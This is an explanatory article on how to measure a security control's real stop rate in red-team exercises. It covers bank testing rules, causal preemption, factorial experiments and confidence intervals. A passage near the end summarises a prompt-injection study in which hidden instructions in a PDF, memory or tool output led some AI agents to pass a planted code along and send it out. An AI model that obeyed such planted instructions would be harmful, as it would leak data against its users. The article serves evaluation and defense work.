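An ordinary positive control, which runs the standard attack with the defense off, would not have caught this fault, because that attack worked very well. With the defense on, the attack failed, but only because the defense disrupted a calculation that the attacker could repair. So even when an attack works well without the defense, the red team still needs the chance to study the defense and adapt to it.

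Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also suggested checks that work with the defense on, such as removing the limit on how much the attacker may change the picture. An attacker with no limit can replace a cat with a dog, so the attack should succeed every time, and if it doesn't, the attack is broken. Another warning sign is that random changes succeed where the gradient-based attack fails. Red teams in other fields can apply the same idea by making the task very easy. If an attack on the company's monitor can't get even a harmless change released, the failure probably has some cause other than the monitor detecting danger.

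The lesson has been slow to spread. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that most of the 12 language-model defenses it retested failed against stronger attacks, despite excellent results in their original evaluations.

### Helping a red team that gets stuck

An attack that passes all these checks may still never reach the control on a live system. Unlike real attackers, who can spend months preparing and can break the law, a red team is bound by a contract and a deadline. The TIBER-EU framework, the ECB's guide to red-team tests of banks, therefore allows a leg-up. A leg-up is access or information that lets the red team continue, such as a login to the internal network or a description of the target system.

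The control team and the test manager must both approve each leg-up. The control team is the few people at the bank who know about the test and manage it (the name is unrelated to the control being tested). The test manager works for the public authority overseeing the test.

Most of the work happens before active testing starts. The red team's plan describes each attack path, the leg-ups the team might need along the way, and the deadlines for providing them. The control team and the test manager discuss the plan with the red team and approve it. The control team then prepares the leg-ups so it can deliver them promptly and without raising an alarm. If the red team hasn't reached a milestone by its deadline, the control team provides the planned leg-up where necessary. The red team can also ask for unplanned help, which the control team and the test manager must both approve.

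Active testing has to last at least 12 weeks, not counting the time spent gathering intelligence and writing the plan. The European Commission bases this minimum on experience with earlier TIBER-EU tests and wants the red team to have time for every phase of an attack. Even 12 weeks may not be enough, since CISA's team had about that long for its exercise and ran out of time before getting into two servers.

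The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* explains that the binding rules are in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and its accompanying technical standards, not in the framework itself. The Act requires selected institutions to undergo such tests at least every three years. The technical standards, set out in a Commission regulation, define a leg-up slightly more strictly, requiring that the red team be unable to advance on its own and that there be no other reasonable alternative.

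When an exercise tests one control, the leg-up has to let the red team's attack reach that control. For example, the bank's tool is meant to spot criminals using stolen passwords. If the control team creates a new account and adds it to the tool's list of trusted users, the red team bypasses the tool. If the tool flags the account only because it is new, the detection is an artifact of the exercise. It would be better to lend the red team an existing employee's account, with that employee's consent, and have the team log in from outside as a thief would.

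The ECB has a sensible standard for information that a bank gives testers at the start of a test: an advanced attacker with more time and no legal or ethical limits could have obtained it. Organizers should apply the same standard to leg-ups. Otherwise, they may test the control against an attacker who could not exist.

### Recording why the red team needed help

The ECB allows a leg-up both when time runs short and when the bank has successfully protected itself, but only the second case is evidence that the barrier works.

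Suppose the organizers of the CISA exercise had given the team a route into one server, SBS 1, and a passcode for the other, SBS 2. The route would have made up for lost time, while the passcode would have taken the team past a working barrier. Someone reading a log that listed only "two leg-ups" might conclude that both servers had repelled the team, or that the team was merely slow.

Sometimes both reasons apply, as at SBS 2, where the phase ended before the team could try to get around the prompt. The log should then record both, because the prompt passed one test but the team didn't get to run another.

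The ECB requires the control team to log leg-ups, and both the red team's report and the final summary must list them. The Commission's regulation has the same reporting requirement. Neither the ECB nor the regulation includes the reason for a leg-up in the reports' required contents. The reports do cover failed attack paths, so a careful reader could sometimes infer the reason, but recording it would be far easier. A useful entry would include the last step the red team completed without help, what stopped the team, what help it received, and what it was about to try next.

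The best time to write the entry is when the control team and the test manager approve the leg-up. By the end of the test, memories of why it was needed may be self-serving, with the bank crediting its defenses and the red team blaming a lack of time. An early entry also makes it easier to reconstruct the attack later and to count attacks that reached the control with help separately from those that reached it without help.

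A leg-up can act as a makeshift positive control. Suppose the monitor blocks a harmful change, and the control team then lets the change through. If the attack succeeds, the organizers know that the monitor blocked a working attack that no later barrier would have stopped. If it fails, the attack would have failed even without the monitor's block. One such run is weak evidence, but it may be the only kind available on a live system.

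### Changing route, restarting or stopping

When an attack gets stuck, a leg-up often shouldn't be the first response. Changing route keeps the exercise most realistic, since real attackers do it all the time. The ECB expects red teams to be creative when they meet an obstacle rather than follow the plan like a script. When a redirected login page blocked CISA's team, it went through a database instead. However, the new route may bypass the control under test. The bank then learns that attackers can avoid the control, which is valuable, but it learns nothing about the control's stop rate.

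A leg-up makes the exercise less realistic for the steps the red team skips, and its effect on later steps is harder to predict. An attacker who had spent three weeks working through the network would know more about it than a team that has just received a login, so the later defenses may look better than they are. But that attacker would also have left three weeks of traces for the defenders to find, so the defenses may instead look worse than they are.

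Restarting a test is easy in a laboratory. AMTSO describes tests in which the tester returns the computer to its original state after each sample. On a live system, though, defenders who noticed the first attempt will be more alert during the second and may have fixed the weakness. The red team will also know more than a newcomer would. A restart makes most sense after a fault in the test itself, such as an expired account, provided that the defenders saw nothing. The organizers should keep the failed attempt in the record and decide beforehand how many restarts to allow.

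If the defenders catch the red team, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, and the test manager has to agree. If that is impossible, the red team and the defenders can, as a last resort, work together for a limited time. One method is "catch-and-release", in which the red team resumes its attack after the defenders detect it, but without surprise. The European Commission warns that security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which changes the outcome. The joint work still counts toward the 12 weeks of testing, so the defenders may have known about the test for part of that time.

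Stopping is unrealistic if a real attacker would have kept going, but it may still be right. The head of the control team can suspend a test that threatens to damage data or disrupt important services, and measuring a safeguard doesn't justify causing a real outage at a bank. After the active phase, the red team and the defenders hold a joint exercise, where the organizers can recover some of the lost evidence by including attacks the red team couldn't complete. The defenders know about the test by then, so the exercise can show whether a tool detects the attack, but not whether the staff would have reacted to its alert on an ordinary day.

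## Finding out which barrier stopped the attack

After an exercise, the red team knows what it tried and the defenders know what their tools recorded, but often nobody knows why a particular attempt failed. At the imagined company, the red team may know only that its harmful software change never went live. The defenders may have three alerts from the same afternoon without knowing which of them concerned the red team. To find the cause, the organizers first have to match the two sets of records, then work out what would have happened if one barrier had been missing.

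### Putting both sides' records on one timeline

The closing procedure of a TIBER-EU test is a good model. After the active phase, the head of the control team tells the defenders that a test took place, and the red team has four weeks to report what it did. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), that report includes a timeline, any action by the defenders that affected the test, and evidence such as time-stamped logs and screenshots.

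The defenders then write their own report based on the red team's timeline. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), they should name the control that detected each step and say whether it stopped the step automatically or a person intervened. For steps they missed, they should explain why the existing controls had no effect. A systematic search of the logs can help, because it sometimes shows that a system logged the attack but nobody had connected that system to the monitoring.

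Finally, the two teams hold a replay, going through the attack together step by step. The defenders may reject the red team's findings, but they must justify this and discuss it at the replay. The ECB also has the teams discuss what the red team could have achieved with more time, which is useful for any attempt that the deadline cut off. For financial institutions that must undergo these tests, the Commission's regulation, available on EUR-Lex, requires the replay within ten weeks of the end of active testing.

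Both reports must include a root-cause analysis of successful attacks, but neither has to include one for failed attacks. This is reasonable for a bank that wants to fix vulnerabilities. An organization that wants to know whether a control works also needs that analysis for failed attacks, and should ask for it in the contract.

Defenders who know that the red team submitted a harmful change at 2:02 p.m. may settle on the first alert they find from around that time. To guard against this hindsight bias, they can save a list of their alerts, with the reasons recorded at the time, before they open the red team's report. Their own report should also list any firewall or detection rules they changed during the test, because a barrier that didn't exist in week two may have stopped an attack in week nine.

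A combined timeline for one attempt at the company might look like this:

| Time | Red team's notes | Defenders' logs |
|---|---|---|
| 2:02 p.m. | Submits the harmful change from a borrowed developer account | The change joins the release queue |
| 2:03 p.m. | | The monitor starts reading the change |
| 2:05 p.m. | Loses access to the account | The login system locks the account after logins from two countries and removes its changes from the queue |
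| 2:09 p.m. | | The monitor scores the change as dangerous and issues a block |

The combined timeline shows that the login system had removed the change four minutes before the monitor correctly raised an alert and logged a block. Anyone who read only the monitor's log would credit the monitor with stopping the attack. It didn't stop the attack, but the fact that it detected it is worth recording.

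This conclusion depends on the clocks agreeing. If the login system's clock ran five minutes slow, the lock actually came after the block. The red team's note that it lost access at 2:05 is a useful check because it comes from a separate clock. The red team can also send a harmless, clearly labeled request each morning so that both sides can use it to align their logs.

### Asking what would have happened without the control

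Once the order of events is clear, the organizers can ask whether the attack would have succeeded without the control. Lawyers call this the but-for test, where "but for" means "without." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea to a remark by David Hume in 1748. The philosopher David Lewis developed the best-known theory built on it in 1973, describing a cause as something that makes a difference from what would have happened without it.

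Lewis's rule for imagining the alternative is to keep the past as it was until just before the event in question, make one small change, and let things run on from there. An organizer who reruns an attack with the monitor off should therefore use the same code, account and settings as before. It would be a mistake to argue that an attack able to pass the monitor would have been better written, and so would have beaten the later barriers too, because that changes the attack as well as the monitor.

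If the attack succeeds without the monitor and fails with it, the monitor made the difference. Philosophers who disagree about other cases of causation agree on this one. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of a formal definition of causation and proves that any single event without which the outcome would not have happened counts as a cause under all three. If the attack also fails without the monitor, the result is much harder to interpret, because the monitor may do nothing or another barrier may have taken over in its absence.

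### Preemption and overdetermination

In the standard example of the problem, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another can.

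Because of preemption, a control may not get the credit it deserves. Suppose the company also has a network rule that stops its software from sending data to any address not on an approved list. The monitor blocks a change that would have sent customers' passwords to the red team. Without the monitor, the company would have released the change, but the network rule would have stopped the passwords from leaving. The monitor is in Suzy's position, and the but-for test wrongly suggests that it did nothing.

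Preemption can also lead an organizer to credit the wrong control. If the company's build system rejects the change before the monitor sees it, the monitor has been preempted, as Billy was. Lewis distinguished early from late preemption, and the difference affects how easily an organizer can spot the mistake. In his example of early preemption, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds his fire when he sees the first pull her trigger. The build system's rejection is also early preemption, and it leaves the monitor's log empty. In late preemption, the second process is already under way when the first finishes, as Billy's rock was. The monitor that issued its block at 2:09 was also too late, but its log entry looks just like one from a success.

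In overdetermination, two causes are each sufficient and neither preempts the other. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two arsonists who drop matches in different parts of a dry forest, where either match would burn the whole forest down. The equivalent at the company would be a release process that needs approval from both the monitor and an engineer, who work separately and both refuse. The release would still be blocked if only one of them had refused.

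Theorists disagree about what counts as the cause when either of two events would have been enough, as when two dropped matches could each have started the same fire. Halpern and Pearl count each match as a cause. Under Halpern's stricter 2015 definition, the two matches together are the cause and each is only part of it. Lewis thought people had no clear judgment about these cases and that nobody should use them to test a theory. Organizers can avoid the dispute by writing that both the monitor and the engineer rejected the change and that either rejection would have been enough.

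They should check this, though. In another of Lewis's examples, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment and the soldiers advance. Both orders reached the soldiers, but soldiers obey the senior officer, so the sergeant's order had no effect. Changing one order while keeping the other the same would show which one the soldiers follow. At the company, the engineer could approve a test change that the monitor refuses. If the change goes out, the monitor's refusals have no effect when an engineer has made a decision.

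### Holding the other barrier to what it did

Halpern handles preemption by asking the but-for question again while holding some other fact at its actual value. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If Suzy hadn't thrown, and Billy's rock had still not hit, the bottle would have survived, so her throw is a cause. The same test doesn't make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit, and with that held fixed, the bottle breaks whether he throws or not.

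The company's two barriers fit the same pattern. For a working attack that both would catch, three statements describe the system:

- The monitor blocks the attack if the monitor is on.
- The network rule blocks the attack if the rule is on and the monitor hasn't blocked it already.
- The attack fails if either one blocks it.

When both controls are on, the monitor blocks the attack and the rule isn't triggered. If the organizers switch off only the monitor, the rule blocks the attack instead. But if they also keep the rule inactive, as it was in the real attempt, the attack succeeds, so the monitor caused the attack to fail. The same argument doesn't work for the rule, because when the rule is off, the monitor still blocks the attack, just as it did in the real attempt.

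This reasoning works only if the records show what each barrier did, not just that it was switched on. Halpern and Pearl had to add separate entries for "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits" before they could use their definition to distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. They also accept that two models of the same events can give different answers depending on what the modeler includes, and they think people should argue openly about which model is better. Defenders and attackers will often have that argument at a replay. For example, if the red team's account leaves out the login system, the monitor's late block will look like what stopped the attack.

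Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to prove any definition of causation right, and the theory is still developing. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses his 2015 definition, with preemption and overdetermination as its two main test patterns, but it also lists several later refinements by other researchers. An organizer can still use the basic method, which needs only good logs and the ability to switch barriers off.

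### A two-by-two experiment

The company can test both barriers on a copy of its system. The red team writes 50 versions of the password-stealing change and runs each one under four conditions. An attempt succeeds if made-up customer passwords reach the red team's server.

| | Network rule off | Network rule on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor off | 30 of 50 succeed (60%) | 0 of 50 succeed |
| Monitor on | 6 of 50 succeed (12%) | 0 of 50 succeed |

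Removing the monitor changes nothing when the rule is on, but when the rule is off, the monitor cuts the success rate from 60 percent to 12 percent, a drop too large to attribute to chance. If the company had tested only its normal setup, with and without the monitor, it would have used 100 runs and learned nothing about how well the monitor works.

The monitor's effect is 48 percentage points in one situation and zero in the other. A summary should give both figures, because the average of 24 points doesn't describe either situation.

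Removing one barrier at a time from the full system also fails to show how much protection the two provide together. The attack's success rate rises by 0 points without the monitor, 12 without the rule, and 60 without either. A manager who saw only the first figure might cancel the monitor to save money. That would make no difference until the rule failed, and then the success rate would be 60 percent instead of 12 percent.

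These totals still don't show which barrier stopped the attacks in the normal setup. Suppose the monitor's log shows that it blocked 40 of the 50 changes when both barriers were on. The rule stopped 6 of the other 10, and the remaining 4 were faulty and never sent anything. The monitor blocked most of the changes, even though the result would have been the same without it.

The same totals could also occur if the network rule cut off the red team's connection before the team could submit anything. The monitor's log would then be empty for those 50 runs. They would be censored attempts, and only the runs with the rule off would provide evidence about the monitor. The company needs the logs as well as the experiment to tell these two explanations apart.

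Evaluators can also check the logs against the totals. Suppose the monitor also blocked 40 of 50 changes with the rule off, a stop rate of 80 percent. By the totals, about 30 attacks would have succeeded without the monitor and 6 succeeded with it, so it stopped about 24 of 30 working attacks, which is also 80 percent. The two figures can differ. If the monitor had blocked 30 changes and the other 20 had all succeeded, it would have stopped 60 percent of the changes but only a third of the working attacks, because most of its blocks would have been on attacks that were going to fail anyway.

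The experiment used only one kind of attack, so its result is not enough to decide whether to keep the monitor. The rule protects against software that sends data to an unapproved address, but it would not stop a change that made the login page accept a secret master password. The monitor might be the only barrier against that change.

Four conditions are manageable, but ten barriers would require 1,024. Organizers can usually limit the experiment to the control under test and the one or two barriers that the logs show acting on the same attacks. They can leave the rest on, as long as a good share of attacks still succeeds when those two or three are off. If they care mainly about the monitor, they should put most of their runs into the two conditions with the rule off.

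### Checking that the alert fired for the right reason

A control may block an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, but do so by accident, as the sanctions filter apparently did in the Bangladesh Bank theft. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to separate the features of a single event. A shopper who is allergic to coconut steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill. She would still have fallen ill if she had paid for the cake, but not if she had stolen one without coconut. Changing one feature at a time shows that the coconut made her ill, not the theft.

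Suppose the monitor blocks a change that steals passwords and also lacks the company's usual copyright notice. The red team should make two new versions, one that keeps the theft but adds the notice and another that removes the theft but still lacks the notice.

| Harmful change with the notice | Harmless change without the notice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Released | The monitor responds to the harm |
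| Released | Blocked | The monitor responds to the missing notice |
| Blocked | Blocked | Either feature is enough, or the monitor blocks almost everything |
| Released | Released | The monitor needs both features, or the original block was a fluke |

If the monitor blocks both versions, submitting a few ordinary changes with the notice in place will show whether it blocks everything. If it releases both, the organizers should resubmit the original a few times to see whether the monitor blocks it consistently.

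Adding or removing code can break an attack, so the red team should confirm that the new harmful version still works with the monitor off. The harmless version should resemble the original as closely as possible. For example, it could send the same amount of data to the same address, but with a public list of shop opening hours instead of passwords. Deleting the whole block of code would remove the theft, the outside address and perhaps the word "password" all at once, so nobody could tell which one had triggered the monitor.

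The organizers can start by testing the feature cited in the alert, but they should test others too. They can list everything unusual about the blocked change, such as its length, its variable names and the hour when the red team submitted it, and alter these one by one. They should also repeat the test on several different attacks, since the monitor may flag one for its harm and another for an incidental detail of its style.

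It can be hard to tell whether the feature that triggered a block was incidental to the attack. A monitor that blocks every change containing an unfamiliar address isn't detecting password theft, since plenty of harmless software contacts new addresses. But a thief does have to send the stolen passwords somewhere. The unfamiliar address was incidental if the thief could switch to a popular file-sharing service in five minutes. If every alternative is slow or likely to expose the thief, the block counts partly as a success for the monitor, because it made the theft harder.

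### When the same attack gives different results

Attacks on complex systems may work on one try and fail on the next, so a single rerun can mislead. In the company's experiment, 40 percent of attempts failed even with both barriers off. If an attack fails with the monitor on and again with it off, the second failure may have been due to chance.

Lewis extended his theory to such cases by proposing that an outcome depends on an event if the outcome would have been much less likely without it. He imagined a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, with a dial that sets how likely the bomb is to explode. Someone who turns the dial up is a cause of the explosion, even though the bomb might have gone off at the lower setting.

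When the rule was off, 88 percent of the company's attacks failed with the monitor on and 40 percent failed with it off. By Lewis's standard, the monitor was a cause of the failures. The company can also estimate how many of the failed attacks would have succeeded without the monitor. Of 50 attempts with the monitor on, 44 failed, and about 20 would have failed anyway. That leaves about 24 that the monitor stopped, so a randomly chosen failure has about a 55 percent chance of being one of them. This calculation assumes that the monitor never helps an attack succeed. Halpern and Pearl mention earlier work by Tian and Pearl on estimating this kind of probability from data, and treat it as a separate question from what actually caused a particular event.

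The monitor's log would list 40 blocks in those runs, but about 16 of the blocked attacks were faulty and would have done the company no harm even if the monitor had let them through. The monitor therefore prevented harm in only about 24 runs.

Running each version once per condition can't show where the variation comes from. Perhaps 30 of the 50 versions always work and 20 never do, or perhaps every version works 60 percent of the time. Running ten of the versions five times each with both barriers off would help to distinguish these cases. If each version always gives the same result, one rerun without the monitor is enough to show what would have happened to that version. But if results vary between runs of the same version, reruns can't show what would have happened in the original run, and the company can only compare success rates.

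Shuffling the order of the runs, as with a positive control, keeps a software update halfway through the exercise from being mistaken for an effect of the monitor. The organizers should also check where the extra failures occur. If more attacks fail at the login page when the monitor is on, even though they haven't reached the monitor yet, something else has changed.

### When nobody can rerun the attack on a live system

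A bank can't attack its payment system 200 times, but the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes several exercises that attackers and defenders can carry out together, some of which can partly replace a counterfactual rerun.

Catch-and-release comes closest, because it removes a barrier from an attack already in progress. The defenders report what they have detected over a dedicated channel. If the red team confirms that the activity was part of the test, the defenders release the machine or account they had isolated. This gives the organizers one rerun without the block, as a leg-up past a working barrier does.

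In the joint exercise after the active phase, the two teams can repeat chosen steps on the live system while the defenders report each alert and block as it happens. This is a good time to change an incidental feature and see whether the alert still fires. The ECB suggests including steps where the defenders closed off a route but the attackers reached their goal anyway, which can show that a control worked even though the system as a whole failed.

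If a step is too risky to run on the live system, the teams can try parts of it with dummy data or on a test system, as in the company's two-by-two experiment.

The teams can also discuss "what ifs" around a table, though how useful this is depends heavily on the barrier. Two engineers can tell whether a network rule would have blocked a particular address by reading the rule as it stood that day, but they can't work out by discussion whether a tired analyst would have noticed an alert at the end of a shift.

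The company's monitor mainly needs the text of a software change, so the red team can also save every change it writes, including those that an earlier barrier stopped, and the organizers can later run them through a copy of the monitor. Some of the 88 attempts that never reached the monitor would then help show what it can detect. The organizers should report these results separately from those of the 12 attempts that did reach it, since the live monitor may also use information that the copy lacks, such as who submitted the change and when.

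All of these methods depend on keeping the evidence. The ECB says the red team should ideally wait until after the replay and the joint exercise to remove its tools and restore the systems. The organizers should also save the version and settings of every barrier as they were on the day of the attack. If a vendor updates the monitor the following week and nobody has kept the old version, the organizers may never find out what that version would have done.

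## Calculating how much the results say about the control

Once the organizers know where each attempt ended and which barrier acted, they can calculate the control's stop rate, the number of attempts it stopped divided by the number that reached it. This rate can be very different from the overall failure rate, the share of all attempts that failed for any reason.

Suppose the company with the monitor runs a larger exercise, in which the red team makes 200 attempts to release a harmful software change. The attack malfunctions in 120 of them. The build system rejects another 40 before they reach the monitor. The other 40 reach the monitor, which blocks 36, and the remaining 4 go live.

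| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate of the attacks | (120 + 40 + 36) / 200 | 98% |
| Build system's stop rate | 40 / 80 | 50% |
| Monitor's stop rate | 36 / 40 | 90% |

Even without a monitor, 160 of the 200 attempts, or 80 percent, would have failed. The monitor missed one in 10 of the other 40, but someone who takes 98 percent as its score will think it misses only one attack in 50.

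The table treats all 40 arrivals as working attacks, which runs with the monitor off would have to confirm.

When no attack reaches the control, the stop rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but the attacks' overall failure rate is 100 percent. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) reports an example from tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI model will read. One AI agent read a PDF with hidden instructions and wrote a summary to a shared memory. A second agent read the summary and sent a report. Wang put a unique code in the hidden instructions and checked how far it traveled.

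When Claude Haiku 4.5 did both jobs, the code never got into the summary, so the second agent never received it and had no breaches. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary, the code reached Claude Haiku in all three runs, and in two of them Claude Haiku sent a report containing it. Three runs are only a pilot, as Wang stresses, but two breaches are enough to show that the agent's earlier clean record did not mean it was safe. GPT-5-mini also had no breaches, because it didn't open the PDF in any of its 18 runs.

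### How far to trust 36 out of 40

Forty arrivals are a small sample. A monitor that stops only 80 percent of attacks in the long run would stop 36 or more out of 40 about 8 percent of the time, so the company should report a range along with the 90 percent figure.

A good choice is the Wilson interval. If the control stopped a share *p* of *n* arrivals, the ends of the 95 percent interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

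For 36 out of 40, the interval runs from about 77 to 96 percent. The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 81 to 99 percent, which overstates the monitor's performance at both ends.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests such formulas on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known true success rates. Even with 100 results per evaluation, the textbook formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula also fails for a perfect score. If the monitor had stopped all 40 attacks, the textbook interval would run from 100 percent to 100 percent, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains. The Wilson interval would run from 91 to 100 percent. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

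Many researchers give no range. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16 percent of more than 400 published AI benchmark papers report any statistics. Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 results, so it would not have calculated them for the company's first exercise, which had 12 arrivals.

All of these formulas assume that the arrivals are independent, but repeated runs of one script are not. Suppose the 40 arrivals came from eight attack scripts, each arriving five times. A standard correction divides the number of arrivals by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per script and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same script. With five runs per script and a correlation of 0.5, the 40 arrivals count as about 13 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 64 to 98 percent.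 Writing more scripts would narrow the interval much faster than rerunning the old ones.

### Projecting the result to a better attacker

The company can use the stop rates to estimate what would happen if the attackers fixed their code or one of the barriers disappeared. The share of attempts that end in a breach equals the share that don't malfunction, times the share of working attacks that get past the build system, times the share of those that also get past the monitor.

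| Situation | Don't malfunction | Pass the build system | Pass the monitor | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| Attacks stop malfunctioning | 100% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| The build system's check also goes | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Bugs in the attackers' code accounted for more of the company's apparent security than the build system did. A competent programmer could fix those bugs in an afternoon, and breaches would then rise two and a half times even if the company changed nothing.

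The projections depend on the monitor's miss rate, which may be anywhere from 4 to 23 percent of arrivals. The 10 percent projection could therefore be anywhere in that same range, and the 5 percent projection could be as low as 2 percent or as high as 12. The range around the 5 percent should be a little wider still, because the build system's stop rate is also uncertain.

### When the missing attempts are different

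The projections also depend on the company's assumption that the monitor would have stopped 90 percent of the 160 censored attempts as well. The company can't check this assumption by taking a larger sample.

This is reasonable if the attempts ended for reasons unrelated to their content. A network outage between two and three o'clock, for example, stops sophisticated and crude attacks alike. But most malfunctions do depend on the attack's content. A long, carefully disguised attack has more parts that can break than a crude one, so the 120 broken attempts may include most of the ones that would have fooled the monitor. In that case, the breach rate would rise above 5 percent once the red team repaired those attempts. The build system may have the opposite effect if it mainly rejects crude attacks and leaves the difficult ones for the monitor.

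Missing attempts may also have used a different route. Wang planted hidden instructions in an AI agent's memory in 24 runs, and the model DeepSeek Chat never followed them. It followed them all eight times when they arrived in a tool's results, such as a fetched web page. Someone who tested only the memory route and applied the result to the tool route would have wrongly predicted no breaches.

#### Competing risks

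Medical statisticians have the same problem, which they call competing risks, when they study one cause of death among people who may first die of another. According to *Standard and competing risk analysis of the effect of albuminuria*, a study of patients with diabetes, d'Alembert and Bernoulli first recognized it in the 1760s while working out how smallpox inoculation affects mortality. Most standard methods assume that censoring is non-informative. As *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* explains, this essentially means that knowing when a patient left the study reveals nothing more about that patient's future. According to the diabetes study, this is rarely true when patients drop out by dying of something else.

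*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that records of deaths and their causes can't, on their own, show whether the causes act independently. For each possible cause of death, there is an age at which an animal would die if that cause were the only one. A researcher sees only the earliest of these ages and the cause that goes with it. Infinitely many patterns of potential deaths fit any set of such records, and one of them always has the causes acting independently. The assumption of independence will therefore fit the data even when it is false.

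The error can be large. In a hypothetical example by Tsiatis with two diseases, 67 percent of the animals would live to age 4 if the first disease were the only danger. A calculation that assumes independence gives 30 percent, even when done without mistakes.

A malfunction, the build system and the monitor can each end an attack, and the company's records show only which one did so first. Collecting 200,000 attempts instead of 200 would narrow the range around the 90 percent but would not show how the monitor would treat the attacks that never reach it.

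Reducing one risk can change how dangerous another appears. President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971, yet *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* reports that age-adjusted cancer mortality in 2000 was essentially unchanged from the early 1970s. Over the same period, deaths from cardiovascular disease fell dramatically. The two diseases probably share causes, so some of the people saved by better heart care may have been especially likely to get cancer. Progress against cancer could therefore be greater than the death rate suggests. Similarly, a monitor may appear to get worse after the company removes another barrier, because different attacks now reach it.

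*Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* (Gorfine and Nevo, 2026) points out that it is often meaningful to imagine a study without censoring, where nobody drops out, but frequently impossible or uninformative to imagine one where patients can't die of other causes. The same distinction applies to the company's projections. Attackers fix their bugs all the time, so the 5 percent projection is always relevant. The 10 percent projection matters only if the build system's check might stop blocking attacks, perhaps because the company plans to replace it or because attackers can get around it.

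Gorfine and Nevo also warn that a medical trial's result may not apply to another trial with different censoring or competing risks. For the same reason, two companies with identical monitors may measure different stop rates if the barriers in front of the monitors differ. A 90 percent stop rate that a vendor measured on one customer's network is therefore only a rough guide to the rate on the next customer's.

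### Best and worst cases

If the company doesn't want to assume anything about the censored attempts, it can calculate the two extremes. The monitor's stop rate would be 18 percent (36 of 200) if it would have missed all 160 censored attempts, and 98 percent (196 of 200) if it would have stopped them all. Peterson worked out bounds of this kind for competing risks, and Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, discuss them for machines that can fail in two ways.

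The upper bound is 98 percent, the same as the attacks' overall failure rate. Anyone who presents 98 percent as the monitor's stop rate assumes that the monitor would have stopped every attack it never saw.

A range of 18 to 98 percent is too wide to guide most decisions, but it shows how much of the 90 percent figure's apparent precision comes from an assumption. The projected breach rate also has bounds. Suppose all 200 attacks worked and the build system no longer rejected half of them. The monitor would then receive 100 attacks like those it had already seen and 100 of the kind the build system used to reject. It would miss about 10 of the familiar attacks, so breaches could range from 5 percent, if it stopped all of the unfamiliar ones, to 55 percent, if it missed them all.

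Unlike a statistician studying deaths, a red team can find out what would have happened in many of its missing cases. If the organizers run the 40 rejected changes through a copy of the monitor and it flags 34, the lower bound rises to 70 out of 200 (35 percent) and the upper bound falls to 190 out of 200 (95 percent). If the red team then repairs 60 of the broken attacks and the copy flags 48, the range narrows to between 59 and 89 percent.

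These bounds hold even if the red team repairs the 60 easiest cases, provided that the copy behaves like the live monitor and the repairs don't change how suspicious the attacks look. The red team would need to choose cases at random only if it wanted to apply the result to the 60 attacks it left broken. The bounds describe only these 200 attempts, and another 200 would give slightly different bounds.

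### When the control misses nothing

A control with a perfect record may still miss some attacks, just as an operation that surgeons have performed many times without a serious complication may still carry some risk. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a formula, known as the rule of three, that they credit to Hanley. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

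The limit is the miss rate *p* at which the control would have a 1-in-20 chance of stopping all *n* attempts. That chance is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Arrivals, all stopped | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 40 | About 7.5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

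The *n* in the formula has to be the number of attacks that reached the monitor. If the monitor had stopped all 40 of them, its miss rate could still be as high as 7.5 percent. Using all 200 attempts instead would give 1.5 percent, an error in the company's favor that nobody would notice from the final figure.

The rule also assumes that the scorer recognizes every breach. According to a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, the recorded breach rate is the true breach rate times the share of breaches that the scorer catches, plus the rate of failed attacks times the share of those that it wrongly counts as breaches. If a scorer never raises a false alarm but catches only 60 percent of breaches, 300 arrivals with no recorded breach put the upper limit on the recorded rate at 1 percent, and the limit on the true rate at 1 percent divided by 0.6, or about 1.7 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues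 found that problems like this are often impossible to correct afterward unless the researchers logged their experiment in great detail.

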